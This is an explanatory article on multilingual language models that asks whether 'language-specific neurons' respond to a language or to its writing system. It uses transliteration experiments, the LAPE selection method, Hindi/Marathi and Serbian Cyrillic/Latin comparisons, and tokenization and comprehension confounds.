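# Transliteration and romanization as tests of whether language neurons follow the script or the language

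## What the test asks: does a neuron follow the language or the alphabet?

Multilingual language models are neural networks trained on text in many languages. Some of their neurons are active mostly when the input is in one language. Since 2024 researchers have called these "language-specific neurons" and have used them to switch a model's output from one language to another. The transliteration test checks whether such a neuron responds to the language or to its script, meaning a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. A researcher gives the model the same sentences in a second script and records which neurons stay active.

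A neuron that fires on Hindi written in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script, but not on English may be detecting Hindi, Devanagari in any language, or a few dozen letter sequences that are frequent in Hindi text. English differs from Hindi in all three respects, so comparing the two languages can't show which of these the neuron responds to. Transliteration rewrites a text in another script without translating it. For example, पानी and *pani* are the same Hindi word for "water". Transliteration into Latin script is called romanization.

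### How text reaches a neuron

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list) and replaces each one with its number in the list. The model then looks up a vector for each number, a row of values learned in training. The number contains no information about how the token looks or sounds. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* that the number for a piece of a word is also unrelated to its value in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, so a model cannot exploit a regular correspondence between the codes of two alphabets.

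पानी and *pani* therefore enter the model as unrelated numbers, and possibly as different amounts of them, since a tokenizer may keep one spelling whole and split the other. The model can link the two spellings only by learning from the contexts in which each occurs during training. Serbian speakers regularly use both Latin and Cyrillic, a situation linguists call digraphia, yet *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) reports that the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence share no tokens.

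The token vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (also called the MLP), which works on each position separately. In its basic form the feed-forward block takes a vector *x*, multiplies it by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

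output = act(*x* W₁) W₂

A neuron is one element of the vector act(*x* W₁) in this formula. If *x* has *d* elements, that vector has 4*d* in this layout, so each layer has 4*d* neurons. A neuron usually counts as active on a token when its value is above zero. The biggest version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has about 2.29 million neurons.

One neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to label. Some researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active components. Each component, called an SAE feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, whereas a neuron corresponds to a single coordinate. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses *unit* for either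 a neuron or an SAE feature, and *language-associated unit* for one that a selection method picks out because it is active mainly on one or a few languages. This term is more careful than "language-specific neuron", which implies that the neuron follows the language before the test has shown it.

### The claim under test

The claim goes back to *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2024). The researchers fed several open models Wikipedia text in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, and recorded how often each neuron was active on each language. They then scored each neuron by language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which is low when a neuron is active on few of the languages, and kept the lowest-scoring 1%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, that was about 23,000 neurons.

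Switching these neurons off damaged the matching language. With the Chinese neurons at zero, GPT-4's average grade for the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 10. Switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Switching neurons on changed the language of the output. Llama 2 often answered non-English questions in the wrong language. When Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the expected language to their average level for that language, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the share of Vietnamese questions answered in Vietnamese rose from 60% to 97%. Answer quality rose slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese. They also print a reply to a Spanish question with the Spanish neurons off and the Chinese neurons on, which is in fluent Chinese except for its first word,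 "Time".

These models are now old, but later work supports the core finding. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models. When they switched off the neurons for the question's language in Llama 3.1 8B and added activation to those for a target language, the model answered in the target language 55.4% of the time, averaged over the languages. The older technique of overwriting activations with fixed values reached 42.8% in the same setting. Tang and colleagues had found the neurons mainly in the bottom and top layers, but in the newer models they cluster in the deeper layers.

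Researchers disagree about whether the neurons are useful for anything beyond choosing the output language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, adjusted them during tests of inference and question answering and found no consistent benefit, with gains of less than one point of accuracy for low-resource languages. They suspect that the neurons also help solve the task, and that overwriting them therefore destroys useful information. Gurgurov and colleagues report that their additive method modestly improves results on some tasks.

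None of these interventions separates language from script. Chinese answers are normally written in Chinese characters, so a neuron that promotes the characters and one that promotes the language would both look like Chinese neurons in a steering experiment, and language-identification software would identify the output as Chinese in either case. Five of the original seven languages (French, Spanish, English, Vietnamese and Indonesian) use the Latin script, so a neuron that fires on French but hardly on the other four cannot be a plain Latin-script detector, though it may still detect French letter sequences. The same comparison cannot rule out script detectors among the Chinese and Japanese neurons.

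Several results already suggest that script plays a part. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in their study were the same, which they attribute to the characters the two languages share. They also print one answer that the model gave to a question in Simplified Chinese while its Simplified Chinese neurons were off. The answer was still partly in Chinese, but it used Traditional characters and included English phrases. This counts against the view that these neurons represent Chinese as such, although a single answer is weak evidence.

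Gurgurov and colleagues found more neurons for languages in non-Latin scripts: 1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, compared with roughly 380 for Swedish. The non-Latin languages shared few neurons with the Latin-script ones, while Swedish and Danish shared 290, about three quarters of each language's total. But Swedish and Danish are close relatives with nearly the same alphabet, so either language or script could explain their overlap. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports a similarly mixed pattern in SeaLLMs3 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, with neurons shared between Chinese and Japanese, between Indonesian and Malay, and among the Romance languages. It also finds moderate overlap between Vietnamese and Thai, which share neither a script nor a language family.

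The strongest hint that these neurons follow the script comes from ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) reports that LAPE identifies many "Japanese-specific" neurons in almost all of ParsBERT's layers. It identifies a moderate number for Hindi and Russian, and few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. ParsBERT has had little chance to learn a representation of Japanese as a language, and the study attributes the result to the distance between the Japanese and Persian writing systems. The ranking fits this explanation because the four languages with few or no neurons all use the Latin script, which makes them similar inputs for a Persian model. A neuron's selectivity for a language therefore doesn't prove that the model knows that language.

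### Four comparisons

Language and script can vary separately, so a researcher who first noticed the neuron on Hindi sentences can compare those sentences with four kinds of text.

| | Same script (Devanagari) | Different script (Latin) |
|---|---|---|
| **Same language (Hindi)** | Other Hindi sentences in Devanagari | Romanized Hindi |
| **Different language** | Marathi in Devanagari | English |

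The usual search for language neurons uses only the top left and bottom right cells, where language and script change together. The other two cells hold one constant and vary the other. Marathi serves because it is a separate language whose normal script is also Devanagari. Each kind of unit should leave its own pattern across the four texts:

| Kind of unit | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin | Marathi, Devanagari | English, Latin |
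|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure language unit | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Pure script unit | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| Token unit | active on its tokens | inactive | active where Marathi uses the same tokens | inactive |
| Mixed unit that needs both Hindi and Devanagari | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Mixed unit that adds the two signals | strongly active | weakly active | weakly active | inactive |

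Real neurons are rarely all on or all off, so the comparison is one of rates. Write *p*(language, script) for the share of tokens on which a neuron is active. The effect of changing the script is then

*p*(Hindi, Devanagari) − *p*(Hindi, Latin)

and the effect of changing the language is

*p*(Hindi, Devanagari) − *p*(Marathi, Devanagari).

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in ordinary Hindi, 20% in romanized Hindi, 50% in Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari, and 5% in English. The script effect is the difference between ordinary and romanized Hindi, 40 percentage points. The language effect is the difference between ordinary Hindi and Marathi, 10 points. If we compared only ordinary Hindi with English, as is usual, this would look like a good Hindi neuron, although most of its selectivity is for Devanagari.

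The table does not settle every case. A token unit that fires on words found only in Hindi gives the same row as a mixed unit that needs both the language and the script. Telling them apart requires checking whether the neuron fires throughout the Hindi text or only on particular tokens. Token units and script units also differ only in how much of the script they cover. A neuron that fires on one common Devanagari vowel sign will be active on a good deal of Marathi too, and a neuron that fires on every token containing Devanagari letters is a script unit.

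The pure language unit is the most demanding of these hypotheses. Romanization replaces every token, so such a unit could not rely on particular tokens and would have to respond to something that stays the same when the script changes. K and colleagues call this the structure of a language, which they define as every property that does not depend on the script, including word formation, word order and word frequency.

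### Why romanized Hindi needs Marathi beside it

Suppose a neuron is active on Hindi in Devanagari but inactive on romanized Hindi. This rules out a pure language unit, at least one that works for every spelling the model processes. The neuron could still be a Devanagari detector, a token unit or a mixed unit, because all three would be inactive on the romanized text. If it is also active on Marathi, which is written in Devanagari too, the script is the likelier cause. If it is inactive on Marathi, script alone cannot explain its behaviour.

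The second comparison is just as necessary when the neuron stays active on romanized Hindi, because it might be responding to something other than Hindi. A neuron that responds to Indian languages in general, or to topics common in the test sentences, would also fire on Marathi versions of the same sentences. The evidence that the neuron follows the language is strong only if it is active on Hindi in both scripts and inactive on Marathi. Romanized Marathi would make the comparison even more closely controlled, because it differs from romanized Hindi in language but is also in Latin letters and also unusual in training data. English uses Latin letters too, but it is by far the most common language in most training data.

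Marathi is an imperfect control because it is related to Hindi and shares many words with it, so a neuron that fires on both may be following shared vocabulary. One remedy is to transliterate a different language into Devanagari. *Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages* (2023) does this with Bengali for a translation experiment, while leaving Marathi in its normal script. But Bengali is also related to Hindi, and it is rarely written in Devanagari, so this brings back the problem of unfamiliar spelling.

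The choice of languages also affects which neurons are tested, because LAPE, as Mondal and colleagues point out, depends on the set of languages compared. If Hindi is the only language in the set that uses Devanagari, a neuron that responds only to Devanagari is active on one language and looks like a Hindi neuron. If Marathi is added, the same neuron is active on two languages. It may still be selected. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explains that LAPE counts a neuron as specific to each of several languages as long as its score is low. Tang and colleagues' counts for the seven languages in Llama 2 add up to about 34,500, but there are only about 23,000 distinct neurons, so each "language-specific" neuron was assigned to an average of 1.5 languages.

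A neuron may also stop responding because the model has seen too little romanized Hindi to process it as Hindi. In that case the test measures the model's unfamiliarity with the spelling, and the neuron might have stayed active in a model trained on more romanized Hindi. Experiments on an earlier generation of models show how much this exposure can matter.

### Earlier tests in multilingual BERT

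Multilingual BERT is a 12-layer model that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, without labels showing which sentences were translations of each other. Researchers soon noticed that it could learn a task from examples in one language and then perform it in another, an ability called cross-lingual transfer. One explanation was that languages share some tokens, such as numbers and names, and that these help align the other tokens across languages. Researchers could test this by changing a language's script, which removes most of the shared tokens.

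Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that transfer across scripts could work very well. They fine-tuned Multilingual BERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and tested it on Hindi in Devanagari. It labelled 91.1% of the words correctly without training on any labelled Hindi. Hindi and Urdu are closely related in grammar and everyday vocabulary. Between English and Japanese, which differ in word order as well as script, accuracy was only 49.4%.

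By contrast, multilingual BERT transferred poorly to romanized Hindi. Pires and colleagues tested it on sentences mixing Hindi and English. The Hindi words were originally written in Latin letters, and annotators had converted them to Devanagari. After learning the task from ordinary Hindi and English, the model scored 86.6% on the Devanagari version and 50.4% on the romanized one. An older system with explicit transliteration rules reached 77.4% on the romanized text, so more accurate labeling was possible. Multilingual BERT's original training had not included romanized Hindi, and Pires and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on such exposure. When they fine-tuned the model on mixed-language examples in Latin letters, its accuracy on the romanized text rose to 85.6%.

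K and colleagues avoided the problem of exposure by inventing a script and training the model on it from the start. They shifted the Unicode value of every character in the English Wikipedia by a large constant. The resulting text, "Fake-English", has the grammar, word order and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other Wikipedia. They then trained bilingual versions of BERT, some on real English and a second language, others on Fake-English and that same language. They taught each model textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in its version of English and tested it in the second language.

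| Second language | Accuracy after learning the task in English | Accuracy after learning it in Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% |

The loss never exceeds 1.4 percentage points. Another model is closer to the present question because its two languages, English and Fake-English, are one language in two scripts. After learning the task in Fake-English, it scored 78.0% in that script and 77.5% in real English. Scrambling the words during training lowered scores far more than changing the characters did. With Fake-English and Hindi, full scrambling lowered entailment accuracy from 59.6% to 43.1% and the score for finding names in a text from 62.9 to 2.9.

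Fake-English is a cleaner transliteration than any natural one because each character has exactly one counterpart and the model is trained on plenty of both versions. But shifting the characters can change how the tokenizer splits words. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) avoids this by shifting the token numbers instead. Its list has 2,048 tokens, and each English token's counterpart has a number 2,048 higher. The two versions of a sentence are then the same length and split in the same places. Romanized Hindi may be split differently from Hindi in its original script, so a change in a neuron's activity can come from the different splits as well as the different letters.

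The two papers suggest that a change of script hurts performance only slightly if the model has learned both scripts, but severely if it has not. This is a strong reason to check that a model can use romanized text at all before interpreting a neuron that stays quiet on it. The results are much weaker evidence about the neurons themselves. Both papers measured task performance and transfer. Pires and colleagues also compared sentence vectors, but these averaged a whole layer's activations over all tokens, and neither team followed individual neurons from one script to the other. A model could transfer almost perfectly even if its neurons were tied entirely to the script, because it could use one group of neurons for English and another for Fake-English and have both feed the same later computation.

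Direct comparisons of units came with the newer models, and the first results look contradictory. Verma and colleagues find that the language-associated units for Hindi and romanized Hindi are almost entirely different, while Karne finds that the same Serbian sentence activates many of the same SAE features in Latin and Cyrillic script.

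## Choosing and preparing the same text in two scripts

The two studies used different kinds of text, which may explain part of their disagreement. Verma and colleagues romanized Hindi, Russian and seven other languages with rule-based software. Karne used Serbian, which people already write in both alphabets. Researchers can also use text romanized the way people type it in messages. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose the script they write in, does this for Hindi and Arabic.

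In all three cases the language and the meaning stay the same, but more than the script changes. The second version may follow different spelling conventions, split into more or fewer tokens, or be rarer in the model's training data. It may also give the same spelling to words that the original script distinguishes. A neuron whose activation drops could be responding to any of these changes.

The Hindi pair below comes from the Dakshina dataset, which Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*. The Russian pair is a prompt from *The Latin Substrate*, and the Serbian pair is invented.

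| Language | Usual or official script | Latin script | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | जबकि यह जैनों से कम है। | Jabki yah Jainon se km hai. | Whereas this is less than the Jains. |
| Russian | Напиши короткое стихотворение. | Napishi korotkoye stikhotvoreniye. | Write a short poem. |
| Serbian | Пекара је поред књижаре. | Pekara je pored knjižare. | The bakery is next to the bookshop. |

### Romanization by rule

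Verma and colleagues used the 997 sentences in the development set of FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. This alignment makes it possible to compare Hindi with Marathi without also changing the topic. They produced the Latin versions with the transliterator in ICU (International Components for Unicode), a widely used software library for handling text.

A transliterator converts characters without regard to the meaning of words, as Android Developers' *Transliterator* explains. Unicode's rule file *Devanagari_Latin.txt* converts each Devanagari character first to an intermediate code for Indian scripts and then to Latin letters. Because the rules are written for the script, they treat Hindi and Marathi identically. This helps in a controlled comparison, since any difference between romanized Hindi and romanized Marathi comes from the languages and not from different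 spelling systems.

The drawback is that the output follows the written letters even where speakers pronounce them differently. A Devanagari consonant carries an unwritten *a* unless another sign replaces or cancels it. Hindi speakers drop many of these vowels, so they say *kam* for कम ("less") although the letters spell *kama*. A strict letter-by-letter conversion of the Dakshina sentence looks quite different from what a Hindi speaker typed:

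| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Letter by letter, with diacritics | jabaki yaha jainōṁ sē kama hai |
| Letter by letter, without diacritics | jabaki yaha jainom se kama hai |
| Typed by a Hindi speaker | Jabki yah Jainon se km hai |

Diacritics are marks added to letters, such as the line over *ō*. Even with the diacritics removed, only two of the six words, *se* and *hai*, match the typed version.

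Other languages have the same problem. ICU converts the Japanese greeting こんにちは to *kon'nichiha*, according to documentation from the search company Elastic. People write *konnichiwa*, because they pronounce the last character *wa* in this word. Chinese characters in Japanese text are even harder to romanize, because their reading depends on the word. 生 is *sei* in the word for "student" (*gakusei*) and *nama* in the word for "draught beer" (*nama bīru*), and a program that looks only at single characters cannot choose between them.

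For Russian the differences are smaller but still visible. An ICU demonstration page converts биологическом (a form of "biological") to *biologichyeskom*, where most people would type *biologicheskom*. Elastic's example converts здравствуйте ("hello") to *zdravstvujte*. The Russian letter е becomes *ye* in the ICU example and *e* in Elastic's, so it is worth recording which rules and software version produced a text.

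Diacritics help make the conversion reversible, because 26 plain letters are too few to give every Devanagari character its own. Most of ICU's standard transliterators have an inverse that converts the text back, according to a talk at the International Unicode Conference (2001). Verma and colleagues made a second version without diacritics using Unicode normalization, which can split a marked letter into a plain letter and a separate mark that software then deletes. The Hindi words दल ("group"), दाल ("lentils") and डाल ("branch") are *dala*, *dāla* and *ḍāla* with diacritics, but all three are *dala* without them. Chinese loses more distinctions, because its tone marks disappear and many characters already share a syllable and a tone. For example, 是 ("is"), 事 ("matter") and 市 ("city") are all *shì*.

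Keeping the diacritics avoids these losses but produces text that the model may hardly ever have seen. Hindi romanized with diacritics appears mainly in dictionaries, library catalogues and scholarly writing. The tokenizer is also likely to split rare letters such as *ṁ* and *ḍ* into several tokens. If a Hindi neuron stays inactive on this text, the cause may therefore be the unfamiliar spelling rather than the change of script.

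Removing the diacritics gives the model ordinary letters but leaves unusual spellings such as *jabaki*. Verma and colleagues report that even the two Latin versions, with and without diacritics, share few language-associated units. Both use the same script, so spelling or tokenization must cause some of the effects in their experiment.

### Romanization as people type it

Roark and colleagues asked native speakers of 12 South Asian languages to romanize about 10,000 Wikipedia sentences per language. The speakers were to write as they normally would in Latin letters and received no guidance on spelling. The content of each sentence stays the same, as in the rule-based method, but the relation between the two spellings is irregular.

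These languages have no standard Latin spelling in common use. Roark and colleagues cite a single blog thread in which the Hindi word भ्रष्टाचार ("corruption") appears as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*. In Dakshina's word lists, annotators supplied an average of 1.8 Latin spellings per Hindi word and 3.8 per Bengali word. The same character can also be romanized differently depending on the sounds around it, as when सं becomes *sam* in *sampurn* ("complete") but *san* in *sanskrit*. A token unit that fires on one spelling of a word may not fire on others, which makes it look more sensitive to script than it is.

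The irregular spelling loses little information for human readers. Roark and colleagues had annotators convert the romanized sentences back to their original script and compared the results with the original text. On average, 5.4% of characters were wrong, partly because of harmless differences in punctuation and digits.

English loanwords are a more serious complication. These lists contain many of them, and annotators usually gave them their English spelling. For the Tamil spelling of "temple", three responses were *temple* and one was *tempil*. An everyday romanization can thus contain English words that were written in Tamil or Devanagari letters in the original. If English units become active on the Latin version, they may be responding to those words rather than to the script. A rule-based conversion mostly avoids this because it gives the loanwords unfamiliar spellings.

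Romanization can also add information or make two languages look more alike. Urdu writers usually leave out short vowels in the Perso-Arabic script but include vowels when they use Latin letters. Romanized Urdu looks much like romanized Hindi, since the two languages share most everyday vocabulary and differ most visibly in script. A unit that fires on both romanized texts may be following the common spoken language. In Arabizi, the everyday romanization of Arabic, people use digits such as 3 and 7 for some sounds that have no Latin letter, so the Latin version also contains number tokens.

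A model has probably seen more of this spelling than of ICU's, but perhaps still not much. Roark and colleagues note that people romanize mainly in text messages and on social media, and that much of this writing is private, so it is generally unavailable as training data. Dakshina also applies informal spelling to encyclopedia sentences, a combination rare elsewhere. *The Latin Substrate* tests only languages with established romanizations and a substantial presence in training data, and Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues warn that languages rarely romanized in training data may behave differently.

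Dakshina's Hindi and Marathi sentences are not translations of each other, so the dataset is better suited to comparing Hindi in two scripts than to comparing Hindi with Marathi. Verma and colleagues used it only for supplementary analysis. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues got aligned material from FLORES-200, the dataset that FLORES+ extends, using 900 pairs of native and romanized sentences.

### Serbian, and how common its two scripts are

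Serbian avoids most of the spelling problems. Its Cyrillic and Latin scripts are both standard and correspond almost perfectly, so the words, grammar and distinctions in meaning stay the same. Karne used Google Translate to translate 90 English sentences into Serbian Cyrillic, then converted the results to Latin script by rule. The translations may be a little unnatural, but equally so in both scripts.

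Serbian text converts more reliably from Cyrillic to Latin than from Latin to Cyrillic. Each Cyrillic letter has one Latin counterpart, but some Latin letter pairs have two possible Cyrillic spellings. Latin *nj* usually stands for њ, as in *knjižare*, but in *injekcija* ("injection") it stands for the two letters нј. Converting Latin to Cyrillic and back would not reveal a mistake, because both Cyrillic spellings return to *nj*. Karne's round-trip test ran in that order, but the problem did not affect his sentences because they started in Cyrillic.

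Foreign names also cause errors. The blog post *Can Cyrillic survive the age of AI?* describes converting Serbian benchmark questions from Latin to Cyrillic, which turned the television title "CSI Miami" into "ЦСИ Миами". A Serbian writer would spell the city Мајами, as it is pronounced.

Karne's main assumption about frequency is weaker. He writes that Serbs use the two scripts almost equally often in everyday life, and infers that any large training corpus will contain the same concepts and patterns in both. *Choosing between Cyrillic and Latin for linguistic citizenship in contemporary Serbia* (Albury-Garcés, 2024) describes less even use. Cyrillic is the official script and, on limited data, appears to predominate across personal and public life, while Latin predominates online. Language models are trained largely on web text, so online usage is the better guide to their training data.

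Croatian and Bosnian tilt the balance further. Both are so close to Serbian that Yugoslavia treated them as one language, Serbo-Croatian, and Croatia officially uses only the Latin script. *Can Cyrillic survive the age of AI?* makes a rough estimate from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Serbian makes up about 0.216% of its text, Croatian 0.230% and Bosnian 0.054%. If 40% of the Serbian and Bosnian text is Cyrillic, the totals are

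Cyrillic: 0.4 × (0.216 + 0.054) ≈ 0.108%

Latin: 0.6 × (0.216 + 0.054) + 0.230 ≈ 0.391%

and the model sees 3.6 times as much Latin as Cyrillic.

The 40% comes from newspaper reports about general usage and may be well off, but the conclusion would hold even if the error were large. If Serbian and Bosnian text were split evenly between the two scripts, there would still be 2.7 times as much Latin text as Cyrillic overall. About 93% of the Serbian and Bosnian text would have to be in Cyrillic for the totals to be equal. The real ratio in a given model's training data is unknown, because developers filter web data and add other sources.

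Croatian differs from Serbian (the usual word for "bread" is *kruh* in Croatian and *hleb* in Serbian), so Croatian training text only partly substitutes for Serbian text. Still, a unit active on Latin Serbian may have acquired its role mainly from Croatian. Training text in Russian, Bulgarian and Macedonian also helps the model somewhat with Cyrillic Serbian, because these languages share its script and many word roots.

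Unequal exposure would normally make the two versions of a sentence look less alike inside the model, so it poorly explains the high feature overlap that Karne found, but it may explain some of the features that differed. Some evidence also suggests that models can handle both scripts. *Can Cyrillic survive the age of AI?* tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning, knowledge and reading tasks. Latin scored higher in 60% of the comparisons, and the author calls the gap very small, although the text has a placeholder where the average gap should be. None of the five models was from the Gemma family, which Karne studied.

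### Why equal token counts are not enough

Because the test compares shares of tokens, the number of tokens per word affects the result. For example, if a typical Hindi word takes four tokens in Devanagari and two in Latin script, a neuron that fires once per word in either script is active on 25% of the Devanagari tokens and 50% of the Latin ones.

The counts depend on the tokenizer. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues note that Llama 2 13B represents Devanagari characters as single tokens, whereas newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's split Devanagari into byte-level pieces. The standard text encoding stores a Devanagari character in three bytes, a Cyrillic letter in two and an unaccented Latin letter in one. A neuron in Llama 3 might therefore respond to a fragment of a Devanagari letter, and the Latin version has no equivalent of such a fragment.

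The difference in token counts between scripts is smaller for Serbian. *Can Cyrillic survive the age of AI?* gives an example sentence that takes 15 tokens in English, 25 in Latin Serbian and 30 in Cyrillic. Over the full set of test questions, Cyrillic took about 20% more tokens than Latin with each of two OpenAI tokenizers. The counts are closer with Gemma's tokenizer, and Karne found average differences of only one or two tokens per sentence.

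Karne then checked whether the difference in token count predicted how many SAE features the two versions shared. The correlation was close to zero (r = 0.055, p = 0.188), and he concluded that tokenization cannot explain the similarity between scripts.

The check supports a narrower claim, that sentences with a larger difference in length do not show noticeably more or less overlap. Even this claim is less certain than it looks, because the same sentences were probably counted more than once across models and layers. A correlation and p-value of this size imply roughly 570 data points, but there were only 90 Serbian sentences. The token counts also differed very little, which makes any relationship with overlap harder to detect.

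Two sentences with the same number of tokens can still give the model quite different input. If a tokenizer splits *knjižare* into *kn*, *ji* and *žare*, and књижаре into *књи*, *жа* and *ре*, both words have three tokens, but the boundaries fall in different places and no piece of one exactly matches a piece of the other. The pieces also appear in different languages during training, since *kn* occurs in English and German words and *ре* occurs throughout Russian.

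Token counts are particularly uninformative in Karne's experiment because he recorded features only at the last token of each sentence. The most important factors there are which token comes last and how much of the sentence the model has gathered at that position. For example, if both versions end in a full stop, the model processes the same final token in both scripts, however many tokens came before it.

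The artificial vocabulary in the earlier BERT experiments avoids these problems because every token has an exact counterpart, but they always arise with natural text. The best available remedy is to align the words and compare activity word by word. The words are still split into different pieces in the two scripts, but long words no longer distort the comparison by being counted several times.

### Can the model read the second version?

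Verma and colleagues tested whether their four models understand romanized text by having them translate FLORES+ sentences into English from both the native-script and romanized versions. Each prompt included eight worked examples.

They scored the translations with BERTScore, which compares a translation with a human reference by meaning as well as exact wording. Here, RoBERTa-large, a second language model, turns each token of both texts into a vector that reflects its context. The metric matches each token to the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. Raw scores from RoBERTa-large are usually above 0.8 even for poor translations, so the much lower values below are probably rescaled, with 0 being roughly the score of two unrelated sentences.

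Each cell gives the score for native text, followed by the score for romanized text:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
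| Marathi | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.23 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.68 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

Spanish serves as a control because it already uses Latin letters, and its scores barely change. For Russian, the drop in score shrinks from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.04 in Gemma-2-9B, so Gemma-2-9B evidently understands most of the romanized text. If one of its Russian neurons stops activating on romanized Russian, poor comprehension cannot be the reason, and the model must be able to understand the text without that neuron.

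The Bengali results do not support this conclusion. In Llama-3-8B the score falls from 0.67 to 0.23, so the model has lost most of the meaning. A Bengali neuron may then stop activating simply because the model no longer recognizes the text as Bengali. Even the remaining 0.23 may come partly from names and international words, which can be easier to recognize in Latin letters than the rest of the sentence.

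Verma and colleagues argue that the larger models' scores rule out a lack of training data as the cause of the low overlap between units. The argument is convincing for Russian and Bulgarian, doubtful for Hindi, and unsupported for Bengali, Marathi, Chinese and Japanese. Their main analysis also uses the two smallest models, in which romanized Hindi scores only 0.14 and 0.22. They did, however, repeat the comparison of units in the larger models.

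A low score also has more than one possible explanation. The model's training data may have included little romanized Bengali of any kind, or the model may handle everyday romanized spelling but not ICU's. Running the same translation test on both spellings would help distinguish these explanations.

The worked examples create a further mismatch. A model that has just seen eight romanized sentences with translations may read the ninth better than it reads one in isolation, and researchers usually record neurons on isolated sentences. A measure that needs no examples is how well the model predicts the text itself. Roark and colleagues compare scripts in this way with

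bits per native character = −log₂ P(text) / number of characters in the native-script version

where P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the text. Dividing both versions by the same number prevents a difference in length from distorting the comparison. A lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. Everyday romanization will score somewhat worse even for a model that knows it well, since no model can be sure which of several spellings a writer will choose.

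### A checklist for the text

- Use sentences that are translations of each other, so that Hindi and its control language have the same content.
- Record who or what produced the second version, including the rules and the software version.
- Use two romanizations if possible, one by rule and one by native speakers. If a unit responds to one and not the other, script cannot be the reason.
- Note which words the conversion merges and what it adds, such as vowels or digits.
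- Check names, abbreviations and loanwords by hand, and count punctuation and other tokens that both versions share separately.
- Compare where the token boundaries fall as well as how many tokens there are, and report activity per word.
- Estimate how common each version is in training data, and include close relatives such as Croatian.
- Test how well every model understands both versions, under the same conditions in which you record its neurons.

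## Selecting candidate units and comparing them across scripts

A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a researcher comparing two scripts must first choose which neurons to follow. Most studies choose them with LAPE. The researcher can then measure the chosen neurons on the second script, or repeat the selection on that script and compare the two lists. These two designs can give different results for the same model because of how LAPE works.

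### How LAPE picks neurons

Tang and colleagues begin with a comparison set, the group of languages across which they judge how selective a neuron is.

1. Run the model on text in each language. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
2. For each neuron and each language *k*, compute the activation probability *p*ₖ, the share of tokens on which the neuron's value is above zero.
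3. Divide each probability by the sum over all languages, so that the shares add up to 1: *q*ₖ = *p*ₖ / Σ *p*.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares: LAPE = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ.
5. Discard every neuron that stays below a threshold in all languages. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the activation probabilities of all neurons in all languages.
6. Rank the remaining neurons and keep those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the neurons in the model.
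7. Assign each neuron to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold from step 5.

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that fires on only one language, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for one that fires equally on two, and ln 7 ≈ 1.95 for one that fires equally on all seven languages Tang and colleagues studied. Raising *e* to the entropy gives an effective number of languages, here 1, 2 and 7.

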